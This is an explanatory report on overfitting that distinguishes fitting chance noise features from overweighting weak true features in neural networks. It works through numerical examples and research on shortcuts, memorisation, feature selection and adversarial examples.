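# Two explanations of overfitting: fitting a strong spurious feature or a weak true one, and which gradient descent prefers

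## What are the two explanations of overfitting?

A model overfits when it does well on the examples it learned from but worse on new ones. The model can be anything from a straight line through a scatter of points to a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers fit a network by giving it examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "cow" or "camel". Any finite collection of photographs contains accidental patterns as well as real ones. For example, the camels in one collection might happen to face left. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) explains that training data contain both real regularities and sampling error, and that a model that fits the data cannot distinguish the two.

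A drop in performance on new data therefore has two possible explanations. The network may have used a feature that, by chance, separates cows from camels in the training photographs and nowhere else. Or it may have given far too much weight to a real pattern that predicts the label only slightly. The textbook section *7.4 Overfitting* mentions both, attributing overfitting either to an attempt to "find signal in randomness" or to overconfidence.

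### Errors, gaps and the word itself

The training error of a model is the share of training examples it gets wrong. The error that matters in use is the population error, which is the model's error over all the examples that the same process could have produced. Most of these examples have never been collected, so practitioners estimate the population error by holding some examples back at random and training on the rest. The share of held-back examples the model gets wrong is the test error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against treating the test error as the population error, because doing so hides noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and any change in the source of the data.

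Networks get their weights by gradient descent, usually starting from small random values. At each step, gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, which measures how badly the current predictions miss the training labels. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This process uses only the training data, not new data. If training continues until the network gets every training example right, its training error is zero and the network is said to interpolate.

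Many settings of the weights can fit the same training examples exactly but give different answers on new ones. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one of these solutions rather than another. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term for all the assumptions a model incorporates, for example through its architecture. Here it also covers the preferences of gradient descent.

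Authors do not agree on what overfitting is. *Generalization (or Overfitting)* (Formánek, 2025) lists six ideas from the literature, including fitting noise, interpolating, and choosing the wrong prior. The two main definitions both appear in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019). The first uses the generalisation gap, R(h) − R̂(h), where R(h) is the population error of a model h and R̂(h) is its training error. Under the second, h overfits if some other model, often a simpler one, has a higher training error and a lower population error. *What is overfitting?* argues that conflating these definitions creates apparent puzzles. "Benign overfitting", in which a network fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well, is surprising only to those who expect the simpler model to predict better.

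In this report, a model overfits when its error is lower on the training examples than in the population they came from. Overfitting is a matter of degree, and *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) notes that the literature sets no formal threshold for how large the gap must be. A gap is not always a reason for alarm. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the best deep networks often do much better on training data than on held-out data. This definition suits the question because it leaves open whether the model learned anything real.

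### Sixty-five out of a hundred

Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each labeled +1 or −1. A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use to predict the label. Suppose two features are available, each also +1 or −1. A feature agrees with the label when their signs match.

Both features agree with the label in 65 of these 100 examples. In the population, the noise feature agrees only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its 65 is a coincidence, and a less surprising one if there were many noise features to choose from. The true feature agrees in 55% of the population, and its link to the label also holds when circumstances change in the ways that matter.

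A model that predicts the label from the noise feature gets 35% of the 100 training examples wrong, and so does a model that uses the true feature, so these examples alone aren't enough to tell which feature is real. On new data, the error rises to 50% with the noise feature and 45% with the true one. Both models overfit, by 15 and 10 points respectively, but the true feature still helps predict new labels, though less than it did in training.

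The same arithmetic applies to restaurant reviews, the example in *7.4 Overfitting*. A website that ranks restaurants by mean rating will put places with a single five-star review at the top. A very high score usually takes both quality and luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next customer. Similarly, the two features each beat chance by 15 points in the sample, but luck accounts for all 15 of the noise feature's points and 10 of the true feature's, with the other 5 coming from real predictive power.

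Counting mistakes understates the harm, because a model's confidence can also be wrong. Log loss accounts for this by giving each example a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693. The table shows the average log loss at three levels of confidence that the label matches the feature.

| Confidence in the feature | Training examples (either feature) | New data, noise feature | New data, true feature |
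|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.647 | 0.740 | 0.709 |
| 55% | 0.668 | 0.698 | 0.688 |
| 50% (feature ignored) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At 65% confidence, using either the true feature or the noise feature leaves the model worse off than ignoring it. At 55%, the true feature gives a small gain, but the noise feature doesn't help at any confidence above 50%. The repair is therefore to lower the model's confidence in a true feature but to discard a noise feature. In the training column, 65% scores better in both cases.

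A standard fix is to mix in fictional examples, or pseudocounts, that pull an estimate towards a starting guess. With a starting guess of 50%, it takes 200 fictional examples to bring 65 out of 100 down to the correct 55%. No finite number brings the estimate for the noise feature down to 50%. Laplace smoothing, a common default that adds two examples, would leave the estimate at 64.7%. The right number to add depends on what one believed about such features beforehand, which can't be determined from the 100 examples.

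### Noise in the labels and noise in the inputs

A model that follows either feature still gets 35 training examples wrong. A large network can fit those 35 as well by using details peculiar to each one, which is noise memorisation. A single network can therefore use a real regularity on some examples and noise on others.

"Noise" has two meanings in such cases. Label noise is error or unpredictability in the labels. For example, an annotator marks a camel as a cow, or the label depends on something the input does not show. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that real datasets often contain some wrong labels. If a model can use only the weak true feature, the 45% of cases where that feature disagrees with the label are also label noise, even if every annotator was careful.

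Input noise is detail in the input that has nothing to do with the label, such as the grain of a photograph. The noise feature in the running example is input noise, and it would be present even if the labels were perfect. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies a mathematical model of this kind in which every label is correct. Each input consists of patches, one of which holds a true feature pointing to the right answer while another holds large random noise. There are several true features, some common and some rare. When some are rare enough, gradient descent learns the common ones and fits the examples with rare ones through their noise patches, so memorisation can happen without any mistakes in the data. A wrong label also pushes a network towards memorisation, because a network that interpolates has to fit that example with something other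 than the true feature, which points to a different label.

### What "strong" can mean

Calling a spurious feature "strong" and a true one "weak" can refer to three different properties. The first is how well the feature predicts the label in the population. By that measure, the true feature in the running example is weak and the noise feature has no strength at all. The second is how well the feature separates the training examples, and by that measure the two are equal. The third is how large the feature is in the input or how easy it is to learn, which the number 65 doesn't measure. For example, the shape of a distant cow, ten pixels wide, may predict the label perfectly in both the sample and the population and still be faint beside a field of grass.

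*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. In their synthetic data, each feature is a number that they multiply by a scaling factor before building it into a 100-dimensional input. Raising the factor makes the feature larger without changing how often it agrees with the label. In their images, they instead vary the number of pixels an object covers. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently more available, networks came to prefer it. The paper also notes that an earlier formal measure of feature "strength", by Pezeshki and colleagues, mixed the two properties.

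Their measure of predictivity doesn't distinguish how often a feature is right in the training sample from how often it is right in the population. This hardly mattered in their experiments, because with 3,200 training examples and a feature that is right 90% of the time, the two figures typically differ by about half a percentage point. With 100 examples and a feature that is right about 50% of the time, they typically differ by about five points, so a feature that is no better than chance in the population can look predictive in the sample.

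"Strong" is also used more loosely, to describe which feature a model follows without explaining why. Given two features that always agree in training, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* calls whichever one the model turns out to follow the stronger feature. For example, a language model learned to tell Spanish code from English prose. When the experimenters then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, it classified the text by language rather than by whether it was code, so language was the stronger feature.

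### Coincidences, shortcuts and more data

So far the spurious feature has been a sample coincidence, a link between noise and labels that exists only in one finite training set. A shortcut is an easy feature that is linked to the label throughout the training distribution, but not everywhere the model will have to work. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which most training photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and then fails on cows on a sandy beach. Another thousand photographs from the same source would show the same link between cows and grass, because cows do graze.

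Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting features from shortcut features by the data on which they fail. Overfitting features fail on new examples from the same source as the training data, while shortcut features work on those examples and fail only on data of a different kind. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the answer, because it had learned location instead of shape. Such a network does not overfit by the gap definition, and an ordinary test set will not reveal the problem.

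Shen and colleagues treat a spurious feature as a noise vector that appears in more than one example, mostly with one label. The feature is a shortcut if that imbalance would persist in the next batch of data and a coincidence if it would not. This distinction depends on how the feature is linked to the label, not on what the feature is made of.

We can see what more data does by adding a green background to the running example as a feature. This feature agrees with the label in 65 of the 100 photographs and in 65% of the population they came from.

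| Feature | The 100 examples | The population they came from | A new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65 | 50% | 50% |
| Weak true feature | 65 | 55% | 55% |
| Green background (shortcut) | 65 | 65% | 50% or lower |

With 100 examples, the observed agreement typically differs from the population figure by about 5 points. With 10,000, it differs by about half a point. In the larger sample, the noise feature's agreement therefore drops to about 50% and the true feature's is about 55%, so the two are easy to tell apart. The green background's agreement stays at 65%, so it now looks like the best feature.

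More data does not always stop a model from using a spurious feature, such as the background in a photo of an animal. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares different reasons why background and label might go together. If the background adds nothing about the label once the animal's shape is known, ordinary training with enough data ends up using the shape alone. But if a hidden common cause links background and label, or the label itself influences the background, the background carries extra information within the training distribution. In the models the paper analyses, ordinary training then keeps using the background even with infinite data. These results describe where training ends up in the limit, but a real network may use the background for other reasons. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan,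 Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the shape is simple to learn and predicts the label perfectly.

The examples that help keep a model from relying on a shortcut are those where the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as cows on beaches or camels in meadows. These are called the minority group. Adding majority examples, where the shortcut points to the right label, can hinder this. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) got low error on the minority group with very large models by discarding part of the majority.

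Larger training sets seem to help somewhat when they also add different material. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text. In one test, models had to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object could mislead them, and each model was scored on the combination it handled worst. That score had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the size of the training set, but only 0.05 with the number of weights. Models trained on a curated set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. Those averages cover different architectures, which may explain part of the difference, but comparisons that held the architecture fixed also tended to favour the larger and curated sets.

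## Why can a finite sample not tell a weak true feature from noise?

In the running example, a noise feature agreed with 65 of 100 labels. The probability that a particular noise feature would match 65 or more labels by chance is about 0.18%, but a model can usually use many features. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, and a network can combine them in countless ways.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent noise features alongside the one true feature, which agrees with the label in 55% of the population. On average, about 18 of the noise features will match at least 65 of the 100 labels. The true feature has about a 3% chance of doing so. A feature that matches at least 65 labels is therefore almost certainly noise.

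### The best of 10,000

A score of exactly 65 is about 12 times as probable for the true feature as for any particular noise feature, so it is some evidence that a feature is the true one. But there are 10,000 noise features and only one true one, so by Bayes' rule the odds are about 800 to 1 that a feature with this score is noise. Even for a score of 70, the odds are about 300 to 1.

In most samples the true feature ranks far from the top. Its typical score is 55, and about 18% of the noise features score at least that high. It comes first in only about one sample in 500, and when it does, it has almost always matched 68 labels or more, so anyone who found it this way would badly overestimate its strength.

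A general rule follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. Let n be the number of examples and p the number of noise features. The probability that a given noise feature's rate of agreement exceeds 1/2 by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), so on average at most p·exp(−2nt²) features do so. This bound drops to one feature when t = (1/2)√(2 ln p / n). The best noise feature therefore agrees with the labels at a rate near

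1/2 + (1/2)√(2 ln p / n).

With 10,000 noise features and 100 examples, the formula gives 71%. This is slightly high because the formula uses an upper bound. The best noise feature typically scores about 69%. The table shows how the rule changes with more examples.

| Examples | Best of 10,000 noise features (formula) | True feature, with its typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.5% | 55% ± 5.0 |
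| 1,000 | 56.8% | 55% ± 1.6 |
| 1,842 | 55.0% | 55% ± 1.2 |
| 4,000 | 53.4% | 55% ± 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.1% | 55% ± 0.5 |

The true feature begins to stand out only at about 1,800 examples, where it is roughly level with the best noise feature. With 4,000 examples, it ranks first in about 99% of samples.

If a true feature beats chance by ε and there are p noise features, the break-even point is at about n = ln p / (2ε²) examples. The number of noise features matters little, because only its logarithm enters the formula. If the true feature agrees with the label 55% of the time, going from 10,000 noise features to a million raises the requirement from about 1,800 examples to about 2,800. The weakness of the true feature matters much more. With 10,000 noise features, lowering the agreement to 52.5% raises the requirement to about 7,400.

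### Many small coincidences add up

So far we have assumed that the model picks one feature. A network can instead give a little weight to thousands of them, and it can then overfit even if no single noise feature correlates strongly with the training labels.

Let the noise in example i be a list ξᵢ of d numbers, each with mean zero and variance σ², and let yᵢ be the example's label, +1 or −1. Multiply each list by its label and average over the n examples:

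c = (1/n) Σ yᵢξᵢ.

Each entry of c measures how closely one noise feature happens to track the labels in this sample. It is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so its variance is σ²/n. Summing the variances of all d entries gives c an expected squared length of dσ²/n, which grows with the number of noise features and shrinks with the number of examples. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies the same calculation to the irrelevant inputs in its neural network experiments.

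A model can use c as its weights and predict the label from the sign of c·ξ. This works on the training examples because each one's own noise is part of the average, which shifts its score towards its own label by about dσ²/n. The other examples shift the score up or down at random, typically by a total of σ²√(d/n). In the running example, d is 10,000, n is 100 and σ² is 1, so the shift towards the right label is about 100 and the random shift is about 10. With this margin of about ten standard deviations, the model gets all 100 training labels right. A new photograph contributed nothing to the average, so the model predicts its label no better than chance.

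The model does use the true feature, but its average weight is only 0.1, so it moves the score on a new photograph by about 0.1, while the noise moves the score by about 10. Adding the feature therefore raises accuracy on new data only from 50% to about 50.04%.

When d is at least n, a weighted sum of the noise can fit any labelling exactly. To reproduce every label, the weights must satisfy n linear equations in d unknowns. These have a solution for any labels as long as no example's noise is a linear combination of the others', which is true with probability one for continuous random noise. Similarly, an exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) asks students to prove that a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n points with distinct horizontal positions. If the model only has to get the signs right, slightly more than n/2 noise dimensions are usually enough for large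 n.

A perfect fit is then no evidence that the model found a real pattern. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) study models of this kind, in which the trainable weights multiply a fixed set of computed features. When such a model can fit any labels, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the exact fit closest to the starting weights. Each input in their analysis has a core part that determines the label and a noise part that is independent of it. After training, the model's output can correlate with a training example's label even when the model is given only that example's noise part. Their upper bound on this effect grows with the square root of the model's error on new data, so the bound is lower for models that generalise better.

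### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how easily noise misleads people who use ordinary regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers. He treated one column as the quantity to predict and the other 50 as predictors, so none of the predictors had any real relationship to that quantity.

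Freedman fitted a regression with all 50 predictors and found each one's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the variable had no effect. He then fitted a second regression to the same data, using only the predictors with a p-value below 0.25. He did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times and got the averages below.

| | All 50 predictors | Survivors of the screening |
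|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic (about 1 if nothing is there) | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression's R² looks good only because 50 random predictors explain about half the variation in 100 rows. The F test adjusts for this, and its result is correctly not significant. The second regression is misleading because Freedman's procedure picked its predictors for doing well on the same rows. It typically uses only 12 or 13 predictors. That many random columns would normally explain about an eighth of the variation, but the selected ones explain nearly a third. The F test is valid only for predictors chosen before looking at the data, so here its average p-value on pure noise is 0.011.

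Screening also distorts the estimated effects of real features. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009) generated 1,000 datasets of 40 observations each, with seven unrelated variables and one weak true variable whose coefficient was 0.05. Stepwise selection, which adds and drops variables according to their significance, gave the true variable an average coefficient of 0.168 when it was selected. In so small a sample, an accurate estimate of such a weak effect would rarely look significant, so the variable was mostly selected when chance had inflated its estimated coefficient.

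A single procedure can therefore overfit in both ways. The final model contains noise variables that should have no weight and true variables that should have less, and their p-values do not show which are which. To correct this, Lukacs and colleagues averaged over all possible models in proportion to the evidence for each, counting a variable's coefficient as zero in any model that left it out. This lowered the average estimate for the true variable to 0.031, which is a little too low but much closer to the true value of 0.05.

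### True features that nobody can identify

A researcher might at least hope to learn whether a long list contains any true features. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 independent tests and is excited to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin's version, called Higher Criticism, makes this comparison at many significance levels and takes the largest excess.

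Their rare-and-weak model describes when such methods can work. Each of N features has a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its link to the label differs from the value expected by chance. The z-scores of noise features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction N^(−ϑ) of the features are true, and their z-scores have mean √(2r ln N). A larger ϑ makes true features rarer, and a smaller r makes them weaker.

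As N grows, sharp boundaries appear. A test can reliably detect that some true features exist if r is greater than ρ(ϑ), where

- ρ(ϑ) = ϑ − 1/2 for ϑ between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(ϑ) = (1 − √(1 − ϑ))² for ϑ between 3/4 and 1.

Below that boundary, no test does much better than guessing. Identifying the individual true features with few mistakes is harder and requires r > ϑ.

Suppose that ten of 10,000 features are true and that each of the ten agrees with the label 55% of the time. Then ϑ is 3/4 and, by the formulas, detection takes about 460 examples and identification about 1,380. These figures are rough because the theory is exact only for very large N. With 1,000 examples, a statistician could be fairly sure that the list contained true features but could not say which they were. With a single true feature, ϑ is 1 and the two boundaries meet at about 1,800 examples, which agrees with the counting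 rule.

A model can still sometimes predict well without identifying the true features. Donoho and Jin also analyse classification with many more features than examples. If the true features are too rare and too weak, the error of every trained classifier tends to 50%. But just past the threshold where classification becomes possible, the error can fall to zero even when nearly all the features kept by the best selection rule are useless. A strict cutoff would do worse because it would also exclude too many of the true features, whose small contributions add up while the noise partly cancels out. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, showed that a cutoff set from the data by Higher Criticism succeeds at the same levels of rarity and weakness as the ideal cutoff.

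Gene data often look like this, with few patients and thousands of measurements for each. In one test on two types of lung tumour, Donoho and Jin had 32 training samples and 12,533 genes. Their method kept 182 genes and classified all 149 test samples correctly. This shows that the 182 genes together carried real information, but some of them may still have been noise.

### One odd example

The difficulty is greatest when a feature appears in only one training example. A training set might contain one photograph, labeled "camel", of an animal lying down and seen from behind. The label may be a mistake, or the photograph may be the only training example from a rare but real group of camel pictures. In the second case, a model that learns from it will do better on other pictures of that kind.

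*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. In many datasets these subgroups have a long-tailed distribution, with a few common subgroups and a great many rare ones. A training set of n examples will then contain many subgroups with exactly one example. Fitting that example's label improves accuracy noticeably if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of the population, but barely helps if the subgroup is far rarer. The learner can't tell these two cases apart because the subgroup appears once in the training set in both.

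Feldman calculates what it costs to leave singletons unfitted. If α is the frequency of a subgroup, the average frequency of those seen exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In his basic model, where labels are correct and a learner often can't work out one subgroup's label from the others, each unfitted singleton adds at least τ₁ to the expected error. His example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, with the i-th most common subgroup having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

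To be as accurate as possible, a learner that doesn't know each subgroup's frequency has to fit useless singletons along with useful ones. Feldman shows this with a population in which half the examples belong to subgroups of frequency 1/n and half to subgroups of frequency 1/n². A learner that knew each subgroup's frequency could ignore the very rare ones and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. If a learner knows only the overall mix of frequencies and fits just half of its training examples, its accuracy is more than 13 points below that of the best possible learner.

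By the same reasoning, fitting a singleton's label is the best policy even when some labels are wrong, as long as that label is still more likely to be right than any other. If the odd photograph belongs to a subgroup with many other examples, those show the correct label, and fitting the wrong one can do harm. The argument also holds only if some subgroups have frequencies near 1/n. If every subgroup is either common or extremely rare, ignoring singletons barely increases the error.

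For fitting one example to help in Feldman's theory, the model's prediction for it must also carry over to the rest of its subgroup, a condition he calls coupling. A network meets this condition if it learns what a camel looks like from behind, but not if it fits the photograph through its pixel grain, because the next picture will have different grain. When gradient descent fits a rare example through its noise patch, as in the model by Shen and colleagues, the fit brings none of this benefit. Feldman's result shows why a good learner should fit odd examples, but it doesn't show that a given network has fitted them usefully.

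Later work has not settled how large the effect is in practice. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, says that in real training sets, models tend to memorise all the examples in the tail, and the useless or mislabelled ones are indistinguishable from those that improve predictions on test examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that proofs of the need to memorise may not apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation may have a further benefit, because a model could combine what it memorised from several rare examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang have also looked for useful memorised examples in real image datasets.

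### What a held-out set can settle

Held-out examples are good at exposing coincidences. If the 18 or so noise features that matched at least 65 labels are checked on 100 new photographs, each will match about 50 on average, and the probability that any of them reaches 65 again is about 3%. The check works because it tests a few features chosen in advance instead of picking the best of 10,000.

It still takes a fair number of examples to tell a feature that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. With 1,000 held-out examples and a cutoff of 52.5%, the check gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time for either kind of feature. The check also can't recover a true feature that wasn't shortlisted, and with 100 training examples, the true feature fails to reach a cutoff of 65 correct about 97% of the time.

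Researchers must also choose the features without using the held-out examples. If a researcher tries all 10,000 features on the held-out set and keeps the best, the counting rule applies again, with n as the size of that set. Cross-validation, a common method for small datasets, splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. It can fail in the same way. If Freedman had screened his predictors on all 100 rows and cross-validated only the second regression, he would already have used every row to choose the variables, and the noise would still have looked predictive. To avoid this, he would have had to repeat the screening within each split.

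Even a perfectly clean test on held-out photographs from the same source won't expose a shortcut such as the green background, because the background predicts the label in those photographs just as it does in the training photographs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models may still behave very differently in use. In several experiments, the researchers trained the same network repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks scored nearly the same on the usual held-out data, so those scores gave no reason to prefer one over another, but the networks differed more on tests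 that imitated new conditions. For instance, networks that graded eye disease from retinal photographs varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

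## What further evidence shows which of the two a network has fitted?

Researchers can find out what a network has fitted by changing its test or training examples. The table shows the results that four such changes would give in the running example. Each column describes a model that follows a single feature, and every feature agrees with 65 of the 100 training labels.

| Check | Noise feature | Weak true feature | Green background |
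|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh photographs from the same source | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Accuracy on such photographs with the backgrounds swapped | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| Probability of matching at least 65 labels in a new sample of 100 | 0.18% | 3% | 54% |
| Training agreement after leaving out one photograph that the feature matched | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% |

Testing the network on new photographs reveals whether it has fitted the noise feature, but detecting the shortcut requires photographs with swapped backgrounds. In a new training sample of 100, neither the noise feature nor the true feature is likely to predict the labels as well as it did in the first. Leaving one photograph out of training is useful for detecting memorised examples, but it reveals nothing here because no single photograph matters much to a pattern that runs through all of them.

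### Changing the test data

A real network combines many features, which makes its accuracy on fresh data harder to interpret. If that accuracy is clearly above chance, the network has learned something that holds in the source population. But the accuracy alone doesn't show whether this is a true feature or a shortcut, or how much of the drop from training accuracy comes from noise.

Researchers can check whether a network relies on a suspected shortcut by testing it on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) report results for Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A network with standard training classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 72.6% in its worst combination of bird and background. For hair colour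 in celebrity portraits, the two figures were 95.6% and 47.2%.

A network can fit all its training data and still rely on a spurious feature. Bayat and colleagues simulated data with a true feature and a larger shortcut that agreed with 90% of the labels. When the inputs contained nothing else, the network learned the shortcut first, then used the true feature to fit the minority group, the 10% of examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label. When the researchers added noise unique to each example, the network used that noise to fit the minority group and kept relying on the shortcut. Because it made no training errors, the problem could be detected only on held-out minority examples.

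This kind of test works only for features that someone has thought of and can reverse. Edited images can also mislead, because a cow pasted onto a beach may have odd edges or lighting, and a network might fail for that reason alone.

### Retraining on different examples

If two networks trained on samples that don't overlap use the same pattern, it is probably real, because the coincidences in each sample differ. It may still be a shortcut, since shortcuts recur as reliably as true features. The samples also have to be large enough for the true feature to stand out. With 10,000 noise features and 100 examples each, two networks would probably use different features even though a true one was available to both. With 4,000 examples each, the true feature would rank first in both samples about 98% of the time.

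Bayat and colleagues use a version of this test to find minority examples that nobody has marked. They start from an existing method that trains two networks on random halves of the data and tests each on the other half. A network can memorise cows on beaches only if they are in its own half. On the other half it has to rely on the background, so its mistakes there tend to be minority examples. Wrong labels cause these mistakes too, so someone still has to look at the images to tell mislabelled examples from minority ones.

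Retraining on the same examples with a new random seed is a weaker test. Both networks are trained on data with the same coincidences, so they may agree because they have fitted the same noise.

### Training on nothing but perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. One explanation is that the network relies on patterns that appear in its training sample only by chance, which an attacker can imitate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attackers can also exploit faint patterns that do predict the label.

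A feature here is a function f of the input x. It is useful if the population average of y·f(x) is positive, where y is the label. For a feature with values +1 and −1 that agrees with the label on a fraction q of inputs, this average is 2q − 1. In the running example, it is 0.10 for the weak true feature and zero for the noise feature. A useful feature is non-robust if the average turns negative when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every input.

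The researchers first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new label for each training image and adjusted the pixels until the network gave that label. A photograph of a cat might still look like a cat but carry the label "deer". Each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the total change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly, that would alter each value by less than 1% of its range. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images with the new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

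When the new labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly. In a second version, every class received the label of the next class in a fixed order, so that all cats were labelled "deer", and accuracy was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed order.

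If the perturbations had contained only accidents of the first network's training sample, the new network could still have fitted its training images by learning that a certain accidental pattern goes with "deer". But that pattern would be no more common in new photographs of deer than in any others, so learning it would not have raised accuracy above 10%. In the second version the score should have been even lower, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary cat a deer. A score of 43.7% means that the pattern added to produce the answer "deer" also occurs in real photographs of deer.

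Two controls support this reading. The researchers repeated the procedure with perturbations from a robust network, which was trained on adversarially altered images and so relied less on faint patterns. With shifted labels, the new network gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the next class's label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content. They also tested the new networks from the original experiment on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs. Accuracy was 55% with random labels and 44% with shifted ones, so the result probably did not depend on quirks of a much-used test set.

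The features in these perturbations are weak in that they are small in the input, even though together they predict the label fairly well. Whether they count as true features depends on how the network is used. Their link to the label holds in new photographs, but an attacker can reverse it, which makes them shortcuts for someone who must defend against attacks.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could instead explain part of the result in the random-label version, at least 23.5% out of an accuracy of 88%. For example, a large, visible feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its link to the label, but a perturbation towards "cat" may raise it by 0.1, and a network can learn from that difference. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the shifted version to exclude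 this effect. In that version the visible feature strongly indicates the wrong class, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse that.

### Perturbations that carry no such feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any feature of this kind. He took one network as the target and trained ten more with the same design but different starting weights. He then adjusted each image so that the target network gave the wrong label while the other ten kept giving the right one. In symbols, he minimised

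L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, right label),

where f is the target network, the fᵢ are the other ten and L is the loss. The method fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled the fresh network 82.5% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment but allowed larger changes. The first two rows below come from Ilyas and colleagues, and the last two from Nakkiran.

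| Perturbations in the training images | Correct label on ordinary photographs | Next class's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, size up to 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| From a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary, size up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Designed to fool only one network, size up to 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost nothing from them and followed the visible content instead. His perturbations therefore exploited peculiarities of one trained network.

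Nakkiran also built a case in which overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

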